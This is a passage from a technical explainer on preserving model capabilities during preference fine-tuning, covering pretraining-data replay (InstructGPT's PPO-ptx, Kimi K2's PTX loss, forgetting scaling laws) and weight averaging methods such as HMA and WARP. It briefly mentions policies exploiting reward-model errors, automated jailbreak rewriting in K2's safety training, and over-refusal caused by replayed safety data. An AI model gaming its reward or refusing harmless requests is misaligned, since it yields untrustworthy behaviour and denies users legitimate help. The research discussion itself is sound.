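Training on a model's own responses limits how much its behavior changes on the training prompts, but does less to preserve its performance on tasks those prompts leave out. Replay covers these tasks by mixing in examples from earlier training stages during preference fine-tuning. When the examples are ordinary pretraining text, this is called a pretraining mix.

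### The combined objective

Replay adds one term to the preference loss:

L = L_preference + γ · L_old

L_old = −E[ln π(x)], with x drawn from the old data

L_preference can be the DPO loss or the negative of the reinforcement learning objective, including its KL penalty. L_old is the usual next-token loss, weighted by γ.

The new term is a relative of the KL penalty. If p is the distribution of the old data, then

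−E[ln π(x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

where H(p), the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model. Lowering the next-token loss therefore lowers KL(p ‖ π). This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, so the model pays heavily for making old text very unlikely. The divergence also covers the old data, whereas the usual penalty covers only responses to preference prompts. And because it compares the model with the data instead of a reference model, the model can end up better on old text than it was at the start.

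### One training step

Ouyang and colleagues used this objective for the final InstructGPT models in 2022 and called the method PPO-ptx. They started from GPT-3 models that had gone through two epochs of SFT, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Each batch of reinforcement learning then went as follows:

1. The model writes responses to 512 prompts.
2. A reward model with 6 billion parameters scores the responses, and the training code subtracts a KL penalty with β = 0.02.
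3. The code splits the batch into eight minibatches of 64 responses and computes the PPO gradient for the first one.
4. It draws 512 passages at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, computes the gradient that would make them more likely, multiplies it by γ = 27.8 and adds it to the PPO gradient.
5. The optimizer updates the weights with the sum, and the code moves on to the next minibatch.

A full run covered 256,000 responses and about 2 million passages.

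### Weight and quantity

The coefficient γ determines how strongly the old data influences the weights. Each step estimates that influence from a sample of passages, and doubling the number of passages reduces the random error in the estimate by about 30% without changing its average.

Ouyang and colleagues varied γ and the number of pretraining passages per response separately. With γ fixed and four passages per response, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, so the model was still forgetting. They settled on eight passages, which worked better but doubled the training time compared with using no pretraining text. In preliminary experiments, 32 passages gave better human ratings, but training took several times as long.

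In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, γ values of 20 or more reversed the losses on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP. The reward on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, while human ratings hardly changed. The chosen value of 27.8 worked for models with 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, but it might not suit another project because the effect of γ, like that of β, depends on the scale of the reward.

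In supervised training, the share p of old examples usually determines both how much old data is used and how heavily it is weighted. The average loss is (1 − p) · L_new + p · L_old, so the old data has a weight of p/(1 − p) relative to the new data. At p = 1%, that weight is about 0.01, and only one example in a hundred contributes to the estimate of L_old.

### Capabilities in InstructGPT

The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with several. HellaSwag tests common sense. SQuADv2 and DROP both contain questions about passages, and DROP's require counting or arithmetic.

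| Benchmark | Worked examples | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
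| | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing in pretraining data reduced the performance drops on every benchmark here and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues report remaining gaps on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. At this model size, the SQuADv2 gap appeared only when the prompt contained no worked examples.

Without worked examples, the mix recovered 78% of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and 69% on translation, but only 15% on DROP. With worked examples, it recovered 74% on DROP. One possible reason is that the model could still do the task but no longer gave short answers by default, which lowers the F1 score. SFT alone had a similar effect, lowering the DROP score by 12 points without worked examples and not at all with them.

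The benefit was also less reliable in smaller models. With 6 billion parameters and no worked examples, the mix barely changed the SQuADv2 score (47.4 without, 47.2 with) and lowered DROP from 12.3 to 10.6. With worked examples, it raised SQuADv2 from 52.3 to 63.8. The claim that the mix helped on every dataset therefore depends on how the models were prompted.

These comparisons probably understate the value of old data. Even the PPO models without a pretraining mix started from checkpoints whose SFT data included 10% pretraining text, so the control already had some replay. The models in the SFT column were trained separately, so their scores are not those of the checkpoints PPO started from.

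The mix slowed forgetting but did not stop it. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

### Why a larger KL penalty was not enough

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to fix the losses with the KL penalty alone. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining mix, used GPT-3 as the reference model and raised β as high as 2, 100 times the default. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Using the SFT model as the reference gave similar results.

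This is probably because the penalty applied only to customer prompts, few of which resemble DROP questions, while randomly sampled web text involves a much wider range of skills.

The KL penalty was still needed with the mix. Human ratings were best with β between 0.01 and 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. This is consistent with the penalty limiting exploitation of the reward model while the mix protects older abilities. The mix also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

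### Toxicity, bias and truthfulness

Adding the mix made little difference to which responses labelers preferred. On prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, the larger models did slightly worse with it. Other measures of alignment changed more. The next table again shows the 175-billion-parameter models.

| Measure | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
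| Toxicity, asked to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, asked to be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Winogender entropy, no instruction | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy, no instruction | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

An automatic classifier rated InstructGPT's output less toxic than GPT-3's when the models were instructed to be respectful, about as toxic when they were given no instruction, and much more toxic when they were instructed to be offensive. Mixing in pretraining text had little to do with this pattern, since PPO alone produced it too.

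Winogender and CrowS-Pairs measure bias with pairs of sentences that differ in, for example, a person's gender. An entropy of 1 means the model assigns both sentences the same probability, so higher values mean less bias by this measure. PPO lowered the entropy, and the mix returned it almost exactly to GPT-3's level. InstructGPT was therefore no less biased than GPT-3, and it scored worse when prompted to be respectful. Ouyang and colleagues think the trained models had become more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices were stereotyped. If so, the mix mostly restored the base model's uncertainty.

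The clearest drawback was lower truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the mix reduced the share of true and informative answers from 75% to 69% in the largest model, from 57% to 46% at 6 billion parameters, and from 52% to 29% at 1.3 billion. The automatic scorer overstated PPO's gains, so the exact sizes of these drops are doubtful. However, human raters also judged the smallest model with the mix slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

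Web text repeats many misconceptions, and mixing it into fine-tuning could easily preserve those along with the rest of what the model learned from it. Ouyang and colleagues warn that pretraining data could make unwanted behaviour more likely if it contains examples of that behaviour. They suggest filtering toxic text out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions to it, but did not test either.

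### How much old text is enough

Later work on supervised fine-tuning found that far less pretraining text can prevent most forgetting. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including mathematics, emails and court opinions. The fine-tuning sets had 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and the share of pretraining text ranged from 0 to 5%. Across 1,500 runs, a 1% share prevented most forgetting and barely affected how well the models learned the new text.

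They measured forgetting as the increase in next-token loss on the pretraining data, and found that a single formula predicted that loss with an average error of about 0.5%:

loss after = loss before + A · D^b / ((1 + B · p) · N)^a + E

Here D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining text. The other letters are constants fitted for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of fine-tuning data and decreases with model size. Mixing in pretraining text has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + B · p times larger.

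B varies widely. It is about 9,100 for mathematics, so 1% pretraining text has the same effect on forgetting as a model 92 times larger. For Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining data, B is 287 and the factor is only 3.9. For the smallest model and the largest fine-tuning set, the formula gives these approximate increases in loss:

| New text | No pretraining text | 1% pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
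| Mathematics | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The constant E accounts for about 0.05 of each figure. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pretraining. Even training only on pretraining text would have raised the loss slightly.

One percent of a typical run was only about 600,000 tokens. One experiment tested how small the set of old text could be by limiting the smallest model to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. A small set was enough for short runs, but long runs repeated it so often that the model memorized it, and the loss on other pretraining text rose. A developer who keeps only a few old examples could therefore get good scores on those examples while the model forgets the rest.

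### When replay helps the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replaying old data can help a model learn the new task rather than slow it down. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction data. Each run had the same total number of steps, so more replay during fine-tuning meant less pretraining. Some replay lowered the loss on the new data in all three cases. The largest improvement was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much new data.

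The benefit of replay depended on how unfamiliar the new data was. In a second set of experiments, the researchers moved some of the new data into pretraining. For code, replay was important when all the new data came at the end of training. When three-quarters of it had already appeared in pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt.

Kotha and Liang also tested the idea on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. Adding public instruction data while training on demonstrations of web navigation raised accuracy by up to 4.5%. Adding web text while training on Basque raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by 2%. These tests measured performance on the new task, so they don't show how well the models kept their earlier abilities.

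Replay may also make the new skill more durable. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, taught models a new domain, with or without 1% general text in the data, then fine-tuned them on something else. Replay during the first stage helped models with 135 million parameters keep the new skill through the second. The effect was weaker in models with 1 billion parameters, though replay still protected their general performance.

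### From supervised training to preferences

These results all come from supervised training, mostly of small models, and Feng and colleagues say they did not study preference-based or reinforcement learning fine-tuning. There are several reasons to doubt that the 1% figure transfers to those methods.

- **The losses differ.** In supervised training, old and new examples have the same kind of loss. In PPO, the other term is a noisy estimate based on sampled responses and their rewards. InstructGPT needed more than four old passages per response to keep the pretraining loss from rising.
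- **The stopping point differs.** Bethune and colleagues evaluated each model when its loss on held-out new text was lowest, and beyond that point forgetting continued. A learned reward can keep rising long after real quality has peaked, so preference training may run much longer.
- **Different abilities are at risk.** Loss on web text says little about whether a model still follows instructions or calls tools correctly, and those are abilities it learned after pretraining.

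Replaying earlier examples also seems to help preserve capabilities during preference fine-tuning. In the CoKL experiments, training on stored answers to old mathematics problems prevented much of the drop in mathematics scores that chat training caused. Lin and colleagues also compared replay with other methods on OpenLLaMA-3B.

It is less clear whether replay can improve preference learning itself. In the CoKL experiments, the stored answers slightly raised the largest model's chat reward but lowered it for the two smaller models. InstructGPT received better human ratings with 32 passages per response, which suggests a benefit, but those experiments were preliminary. A controlled test would train models on the same preferences with different amounts of old data, then have people or a judge model compare the responses.

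### Replay in recent reinforcement learning

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes adding such a loss, which it calls a PTX loss, during reinforcement learning, following the InstructGPT method. Kimi K2 is a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its reinforcement learning combined checkable tasks, such as mathematics and code, with subjective ones, such as creative writing, for which the model compared its own outputs.

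The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes adding a loss on hand-selected, high-quality samples, rather than random web text, during reinforcement learning. The loss was meant to keep the model from forgetting this data and from overfitting to the limited set of reinforcement learning tasks. According to the report, it substantially improved generalization across domains. The description gives no coefficient, dataset size or comparison run without the loss, so it is evidence that a developer found replay worthwhile at this scale, but it doesn't show how much replay helped.

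The rest of K2's objective helps explain why replay might matter there. For each response y to a prompt x, the training code minimizes

( r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ · ln( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) )²

where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt, τ is a regularization coefficient and π_old is the version of the model that generated the response. Because π_old moves along with the model, this term limits each update but does not hold the model near its starting point. The PTX loss gives the model a fixed anchor.

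The successor model may not have kept this practice. The reinforcement learning objective in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) has a similar term for the previous policy and a new clipping rule, but no PTX loss. The clipping rule sets the gradient to zero for tokens whose probability has moved too far from its value under the previous policy. This keeps training stable in long tasks with many tool calls, but neither the rule nor the previous-policy term ties the model to old data.

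### What to replay

Replay protects the skills that the old examples cover, and probably some closely related ones. The protection can be narrow. For the largest model in the CoKL experiments, it hardly extended to mathematics problems harder than the stored ones.

The choice of old data therefore depends on which abilities are at risk:

| Old data | What it mainly protects | What it leaves out |
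|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Broad knowledge, languages, fluent continuation of text | Chat format, tool use, refusals |
| Instruction examples | Following instructions, answer formats | Rare facts and languages that few instructions touch |
| Task examples | The chosen tasks, such as mathematics or tool calls | Tasks that nobody thought to include |
| Safety examples | Refusal of the kinds of request included | New attacks, and harmless requests that sound dangerous |

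A few well-chosen examples might prevent losses like the one in Yuan's study, where the model became much worse at choosing routing labels despite a retention term. Mixing in labeling examples would have trained that behaviour directly, although the study doesn't show how many would have been needed.

Safety examples need particular care because a next-token loss trains the model to imitate fixed refusals. If the replayed set contains only harmful requests, the model may learn to refuse more often in general. A better set would also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, each with a helpful answer. The same applies when a developer mixes safety data into later fine-tuning with LoRA.

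An alternative is to keep old prompts but have the model write new responses and score them with a reward. K2's developers did this for safety as part of the same reinforcement learning run. One model repeatedly rewrote harmful requests into harder jailbreaks, K2 responded, and a judge model marked each response as a success or failure using a task-specific rubric. Unlike stored responses, newly scored ones can reflect changes in the model during training. But each prompt requires sampling a response and running a judge, and the judge's errors become part of the training signal. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* does not isolate how much this protected K2's safety.

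### When the original data is unavailable

Most people who fine-tune an open model have its weights but not its training data, but they can use similar public data instead. For the web navigation experiment, Kotha and Liang replaced Llama's unreleased instruction data with OpenHermes or UltraChat, two public instruction datasets. For the Basque experiment, they replaced its pretraining data with SlimPajama, a public collection of web text and other sources. The substitutes helped with the new task in both experiments, so the data evidently doesn't have to match exactly for that purpose. A rough match may not preserve a model's particular refusals or answer formats, though, because a public dataset reflects the habits of other models or people.

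Another solution is to collect prompts that resemble the old tasks, then either train on the original model's responses to them or penalize divergence from its output probabilities. The second option, known as learning without forgetting, provides more information because it compares the original and fine-tuned models' probabilities for every possible next token rather than only the sampled one.

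*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) trains agents with reinforcement learning, using a method that relies on the model following instructions that training never rewards directly, including one to refine its own actions. As training went on, the model became worse at following these instructions, and in every run the score eventually collapsed to zero. A KL penalty toward the initial model, applied to the outputs for those instructions, prevented the collapse. But training for longer with the penalty did not improve final performance much, and the main experiments instead stopped before the collapse.

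A frozen copy of the model can therefore substitute for old data if someone knows which prompts to protect. This is consistent with the forgetting that Chen and colleagues saw after self-SFT, which trains on the initial model's answers to the new task. Self-generated replay would instead train on that model's answers to old prompts.

Self-generated data reproduces the original model's mistakes and can't restore abilities that model had already lost. If a model got worse at translation during SFT, replaying the SFT model's translations will at best keep its translation ability at that level, while good pretraining text could improve it.

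### Diluting preferences and restoring old behaviour

Replay can also work against the preferences. The risk is greatest when the old data contains answers to the same kinds of prompt. For a single prompt, suppose the old answers have distribution p and there is no KL penalty. The policy that maximizes reward plus γ times the log-likelihood of the old answers is

π(y) = γ · p(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any answer that appears in the old data keeps some probability, however low its reward.

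In the three-response example, the old probabilities of A, B and C are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The table compares replay with an ordinary KL penalty, at strengths that make C equally likely:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, γ = 0.07 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 96% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 96% |

Replay leaves A, the answer with the lowest reward, about ten times as likely as the KL penalty does. This helps if A is a valid but unfashionable style of answer, but it is a serious drawback if A is harmful. In real training, old and new prompts usually overlap much less, so the conflict is weaker. InstructGPT's lower truthfulness with the pretraining mix is still consistent with such a conflict.

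Even harmless old data leaves less of the training for new data. In the Thinking Machines Lab test, mixing in chat data preserved most of the model's instruction following, but the model learned less from the new documents. Some of that loss can come from having fewer new examples rather than from any conflict between the old and new data. Kotha and Liang point out that if a share ρ of the training data is replayed, keeping the amount of new data constant takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, which is 1% more at a share of 1% and 43% more at 30%.

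The simplest precaution is to check old examples against the new preferences before replaying them. For instruction and safety data, a developer could score each stored response with the current reward model and discard those with low scores. Errors in the reward model would then also affect which examples are replayed, so a person should review a sample of the discarded responses.

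## Weight averaging

Replay needs old data and extra training, and weight interpolation needs neither. It takes two saved copies of a model, one from before alignment training and one from after, and averages them parameter by parameter:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

A parameter that was 0.20 before training and 0.30 after it becomes 0.25 at α = 0.5. The result is one model of the usual size, so it takes no more compute to run. A developer can also try many values of α after a single training run, whereas each new KL coefficient β requires another training run.

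### Why the midpoint can be a good bargain

Suppose only one direction in the weights matters. The old model sits at 0, where the capability loss is lowest, and the aligned model sits at 1, where the alignment loss is lowest. If both losses are quadratic, a model at α has incurred α² of the capability loss and still has (1 − α)² of the alignment loss left to remove:

| α | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
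|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment gain kept | 19% | 36% | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| Capability loss incurred | 1% | 4% | 25% | 64% | 81% |

The midpoint performs well because each curve is flat near its minimum. The first steps away from the old model reduce capability only slightly, and the last steps toward the aligned model do little to improve alignment.

Real models can violate these assumptions. If the capability loss already slopes at the old model, even the first steps reduce capability noticeably. If the loss is linear, the midpoint incurs 50% of it. When training stops well short of the alignment optimum, the last steps still improve alignment substantially. With the optimum at 2 instead of 1, the midpoint keeps 58% of the gain. The optimum can also lie between the two models, for example because training went on to exploit errors in the reward model. If it lies at 0.6, the midpoint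 is better aligned than either endpoint.

Early stopping is a stronger alternative to weight averaging than it appears in the table. In one dimension, a training run from 0 to 1 passes through the midpoint, so stopping there gives the same result as averaging the endpoints. In more dimensions, training moves fastest in the directions to which the alignment loss is most sensitive, so its path curves away from the straight line that contains the averages.

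Suppose alignment is four times as sensitive to one direction in weight space as to another. If capabilities have the same sensitivities, stopping gradient descent at 75% of the alignment gain causes 30% of the capability loss, compared with 25% for averaging. If capabilities are instead four times as sensitive to the second direction, stopping there causes only 11%. In this example, averaging does better than early stopping when alignment and capabilities are most sensitive to the same direction. We can't determine from theory whether this is the case in a language model, but Lin and colleagues found that averaging had a better tradeoff on OpenLLaMA-3B than nearly all the alternatives they tried.

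### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging fails if performance collapses somewhere between the two models. This can happen with separately trained networks even when they compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute x₁ − x₂ if the first unit takes x₁ as input and has an output weight of 1, and the second takes x₂ and has an output weight of −1. A second network with the same units in the opposite order computes the same function, but averaging the two networks' weights makes both output weights zero, so the output is always zero.

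Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly avoid this problem because they inherit the same arrangement of units. Linear mode connectivity means performance stays high along the straight line between two models' weights. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an empirical observation about models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, so it is not guaranteed to hold for a given pair.

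*BUMP* (2026) tests mixing the weights of separately trained ResNet-20 image classifiers in pairs, with and without first reordering the units of one network to match the other. When the units were matched, mixing in a small share of the second network's weights raised accuracy above that of the first network alone. Without matching, this gain was absent or much smaller.

Text generated by interpolated models can also stay coherent. *Rewarded soups* (2023) describes interpolating between two summarization models, one trained with a reward for completeness and the other for faithfulness. The summaries' perplexity, which measures how improbable they are under other language models, moved from one endpoint's value to the other's without a jump.

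### Different ratios for different layers

Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into an input block (layers 1–8), a middle block (9–17) and an output block (18–26). They averaged one block at a time with its pre-RLHF weights and kept the post-RLHF weights in the other two. The tradeoff between reward and general language ability differed clearly between blocks. Averaging only the input block raised both the reward and the scores on general language tasks. This held after DPO, PPO and their main method, which repeatedly fine-tunes the model on the best of 32 sampled responses.

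They explain this by the diversity of features. A feature here is any pattern that a classifier can use, such as an animal's shape or the texture of its coat. Suppose two models each rely on n features, n_o of which they have in common, and each feature fails with probability p. If both models do the same task, then

accuracy of one model = F( (1 − p) · √n )

accuracy of the average = F( (1 − p) · √2 · n / √(n + n_o) )

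where F is an increasing function. With no features in common, the average is as accurate as a single model with 2n features. With half in common it matches a model with 4n/3 features, and with all in common it gains nothing. If the two tasks have no labels in common, averaging changes the accuracy on neither. Early layers deal with things every language task needs, such as representing words, so general tasks and alignment look most alike there. By this argument averaging should help most in the input block.

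The proof covers a one-layer classifier and an equal mix of two models. It assumes that features are orthogonal, noise is small, and both models use the same number of features. It applies to transformer blocks only by analogy.

The input-block experiment is better evidence than the theorem, which fits RLHF poorly in two ways. In the theory, averaging never lowers accuracy on either task, while real interpolation usually raises it on one and lowers it on the other. The benefit also depends on the models having learned different features, but an RLHF model presumably still uses most of the features of the model it was trained from.

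Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA) gives each block its own ratio. The developer fixes the mean ratio α and searches for the three block ratios that earn the highest reward. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues had the RLHF model answer training prompts and sampled about 2,000 responses from the 5,000 with the highest rewards. They then chose the ratios that made these responses most likely under the merged model.

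HMA beat a single ratio with every RLHF algorithm tested. Using six or nine blocks instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, so finer control seems to lead to overfitting. AdaMerging, an earlier method that tunes the ratio of every layer on a chosen task, seems to overfit more severely. After tuning on reading comprehension, it did poorly on common sense.

HMA needs only preference data, which is useful because nobody has a tuning set for every ability a model might lose. Lin and colleagues also applied it, with α = 0.2, to two public 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr-7B-β (a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO) and Zephyr-7B-Gemma (based on Gemma-7B). They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge.

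| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | French to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every number rose slightly. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the first model gained about ten wins and the second about two. The table has no scores for the models before DPO, so it doesn't show what share of the alignment tax HMA recovered. Lin and colleagues used PairRM, an open preference model, instead of GPT-4 to compare HMA with a plain average at the same α, and HMA scored higher.

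### What α = 0.2 means

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 as a default, saying that it reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. In all their formulas, α multiplies the post-RLHF weights, so the recommended model, taken literally, is 80% pre-RLHF and 20% post-RLHF weights.

It is surprising that the merged Zephyr won more often than the fully aligned one, because α = 0.2 keeps 36% of the alignment gain in the quadratic example. DPO may have gone well past the best point, or the experiments may have used the opposite convention from the formulas. The formula in the implementation notes is also puzzling, because it makes the three block ratios add up to α instead of averaging α, so their mean at α = 0.2 would be about 0.07.

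Some papers also use α as the weight on the earlier model. Before copying a recommended value, a developer should check whether α = 0 or α = 1 reproduces the earlier model, and should still test several values.

### Accuracy and calibration along the path

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged the official base and instruct versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and evaluated models at points between the two. Because they started from the pretrained base, their results reflect SFT and everything after it, not just preference training. They used IFEval, an instruction-following test, as their main measure of alignment and had no preference win rate.

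Post-training damaged calibration in all seven Gemma and Qwen models. Their expected calibration error on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66, while accuracy rose in some models and fell in others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

The table follows Gemma-3-12B from base to instruct. MATH here means only the hardest problems in that benchmark.

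| α | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.17 | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 |

Averaging the weights of the base and instruct models raised MMLU-Pro accuracy to a peak of 44.3% at α = 0.4, more than 4 points above the instruct model and almost 2 above the base. Hu and colleagues call such merges "sweet spots" and suggest α = 0.5 as a default.

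At the default α = 0.5, Gemma-3-12B kept only about half of its IFEval gain from post-training, a large loss for an assistant. The added calibration error grew almost in proportion to α, without the favorable curve of the quadratic example. A ratio of 0.9 looks better for this model because it kept 98% of the IFEval gain, lost less than a point on MATH, and removed a fifth of the added calibration error.

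Other models did not do as well at 0.9:

| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%), instruct → merge | Calibration error | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.8 → 28.5 | 0.64 → 0.53 | 70.4 → 60.8 | 38.1 → 37.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.8 → 41.4 | 0.53 → 0.43 | 77.1 → 76.2 | 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 47.8 → 49.8 | 0.48 → 0.34 | 80.6 → 77.6 | 63.1 → 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 → 45.0 | 0.45 → 0.28 | 71.4 → 56.8 | 49.0 → 35.8 |
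| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7 → 37.7 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 73.0 → 39.2 | 19.9 → 15.3 |

Mixing 10% of the base model back into the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B removed most of the calibration error added by post-training, but lowered its instruction-following score by 34 points. Qwen2.5-7B lost about 15 points on instruction following and 13 on MATH. The claim that merging improves on the instruct model holds for accuracy and calibration on multiple-choice knowledge tests, but not for every skill learned in post-training.

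Some of the IFEval scores may reflect how the test was run. At α = 0.7, two ways of averaging Qwen2.5-7B produced models that scored almost the same on the other four benchmarks but 55.8 and 34.0 on IFEval. A difference in prompt formatting would more plausibly explain this gap than a difference in weights.

Hu and colleagues report that merging helps more as models grow. In Gemma 3, the best merge beat the instruct model on MMLU-Pro by 0.9 points at 4B and by over 4 points at 12B and 27B. Qwen2.5 does not follow the trend, with best gains of 1.3 points at 1.5B, 5.1 at 3B and 2.8 at 7B. They picked each best ratio on the test they report, which slightly inflates the gains. However, the larger Gemma models have smooth curves, so their gains of 4 points are unlikely to be luck.

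Applying more than the full change from base to instruct weights (α > 1) does not work. In Gemma-3-12B, the IFEval score was 75.4% at α = 1.1, 58.8% at 1.5 and 10.4% at 2. The MATH score fell to 0.6% at α = 2.

Temperature scaling, the usual fix for overconfidence, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Unlike merging, it can't change how the answers rank, so it can't change accuracy. It also needs labeled examples to set the constant. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training drives the weights into a narrow minimum, and that averaging moves them back toward a flatter region where confidence is lower. They offer this as an interpretation and have no formal theory of why a merged model can outperform both of the models it combines.

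### Diversity

Averaging also restored some variety. On NoveltyBench, which measures how many distinct ideas a model produces for open-ended prompts, the instruct version of Gemma-3-12B repeated itself, while the base version wrote varied but less useful answers. Intermediate merges of the two kept much of the base version's variety and much of the instruct version's usefulness.

A related test, SimBench, measures how well a model predicts the distribution of a group's answers, for instance on a moral dilemma. The best merge scored 20.4, against 18.2 for the instruct model and 7.7 for the base. An overconfident model should do badly because it puts nearly all its probability on one answer even when people disagree. The base model is well calibrated but presumably worse at interpreting the task, which may be why merging it with the instruct model scored higher than either alone.

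### Where merging did not help

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) reached a less favorable conclusion. It studied nearly 30 pairs of models and tracked individual questions, because average accuracy can hide forgetting when a model also learns new facts. Its measure of forgetting counts the questions a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, minus the number expected from guessing. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, guessing would explain a change from right to wrong on about 2% of questions.

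One study merged three 7-billion-parameter models with the checkpoints each had started from by interpolating their weights. Adding even a small share of the earlier checkpoint made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse and OpenThinker3-7B severely worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still got a moderate number of questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The study concludes that merging does not yet reliably reduce forgetting.

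In the main comparison, the "before" model is the specialized one and the "after" model is the merge, so forgetting means losing what the specialized model could do. Recovered knowledge would show up as questions that changed from wrong to right. The Coder merge had few of those, even though the coding stage had caused some forgetting that the merge could have reversed.

None of these three models is an example of preference fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder was further pretrained on a very large body of code, and the OpenThinker models were trained on large sets of written-out reasoning. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights had moved further apart than in most merging studies, which would make linear interpolation between them riskier. They also suggest that their results may reflect merging only two checkpoints, while earlier work often merged eight or more. But the number of checkpoints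 can't explain the contrast with Lin and colleagues or Hu and colleagues, who also merged two.

Distance between the checkpoints is thus the better explanation, but it remains a hypothesis. Hu and colleagues merged base models with versions that had gone through the developers' entire post-training, and they still found useful merges even though those checkpoints are also far apart. Averaging is most promising after a short preference stage on top of an SFT model, and least promising for a model that has learned a new specialty.

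### WARP

The methods so far average once, after training has finished. Weight averaged rewarded policies (WARP), from Google DeepMind, uses averaging during training as well. Ramé and colleagues tested it on Gemma 7B with a variant of REINFORCE. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Two copies of the model train separately on the same prompts in a different order. Each has a KL penalty toward a moving average of its own weights.
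2. Spherical interpolation merges the two trained copies.
3. Linear interpolation moves the merged model most of the way back to the weights it started from.
4. The result becomes the starting point of the next iteration.

In the first step, the reference model changes a little after every update:

θ_ref ← 0.99 · θ_ref + 0.01 · θ

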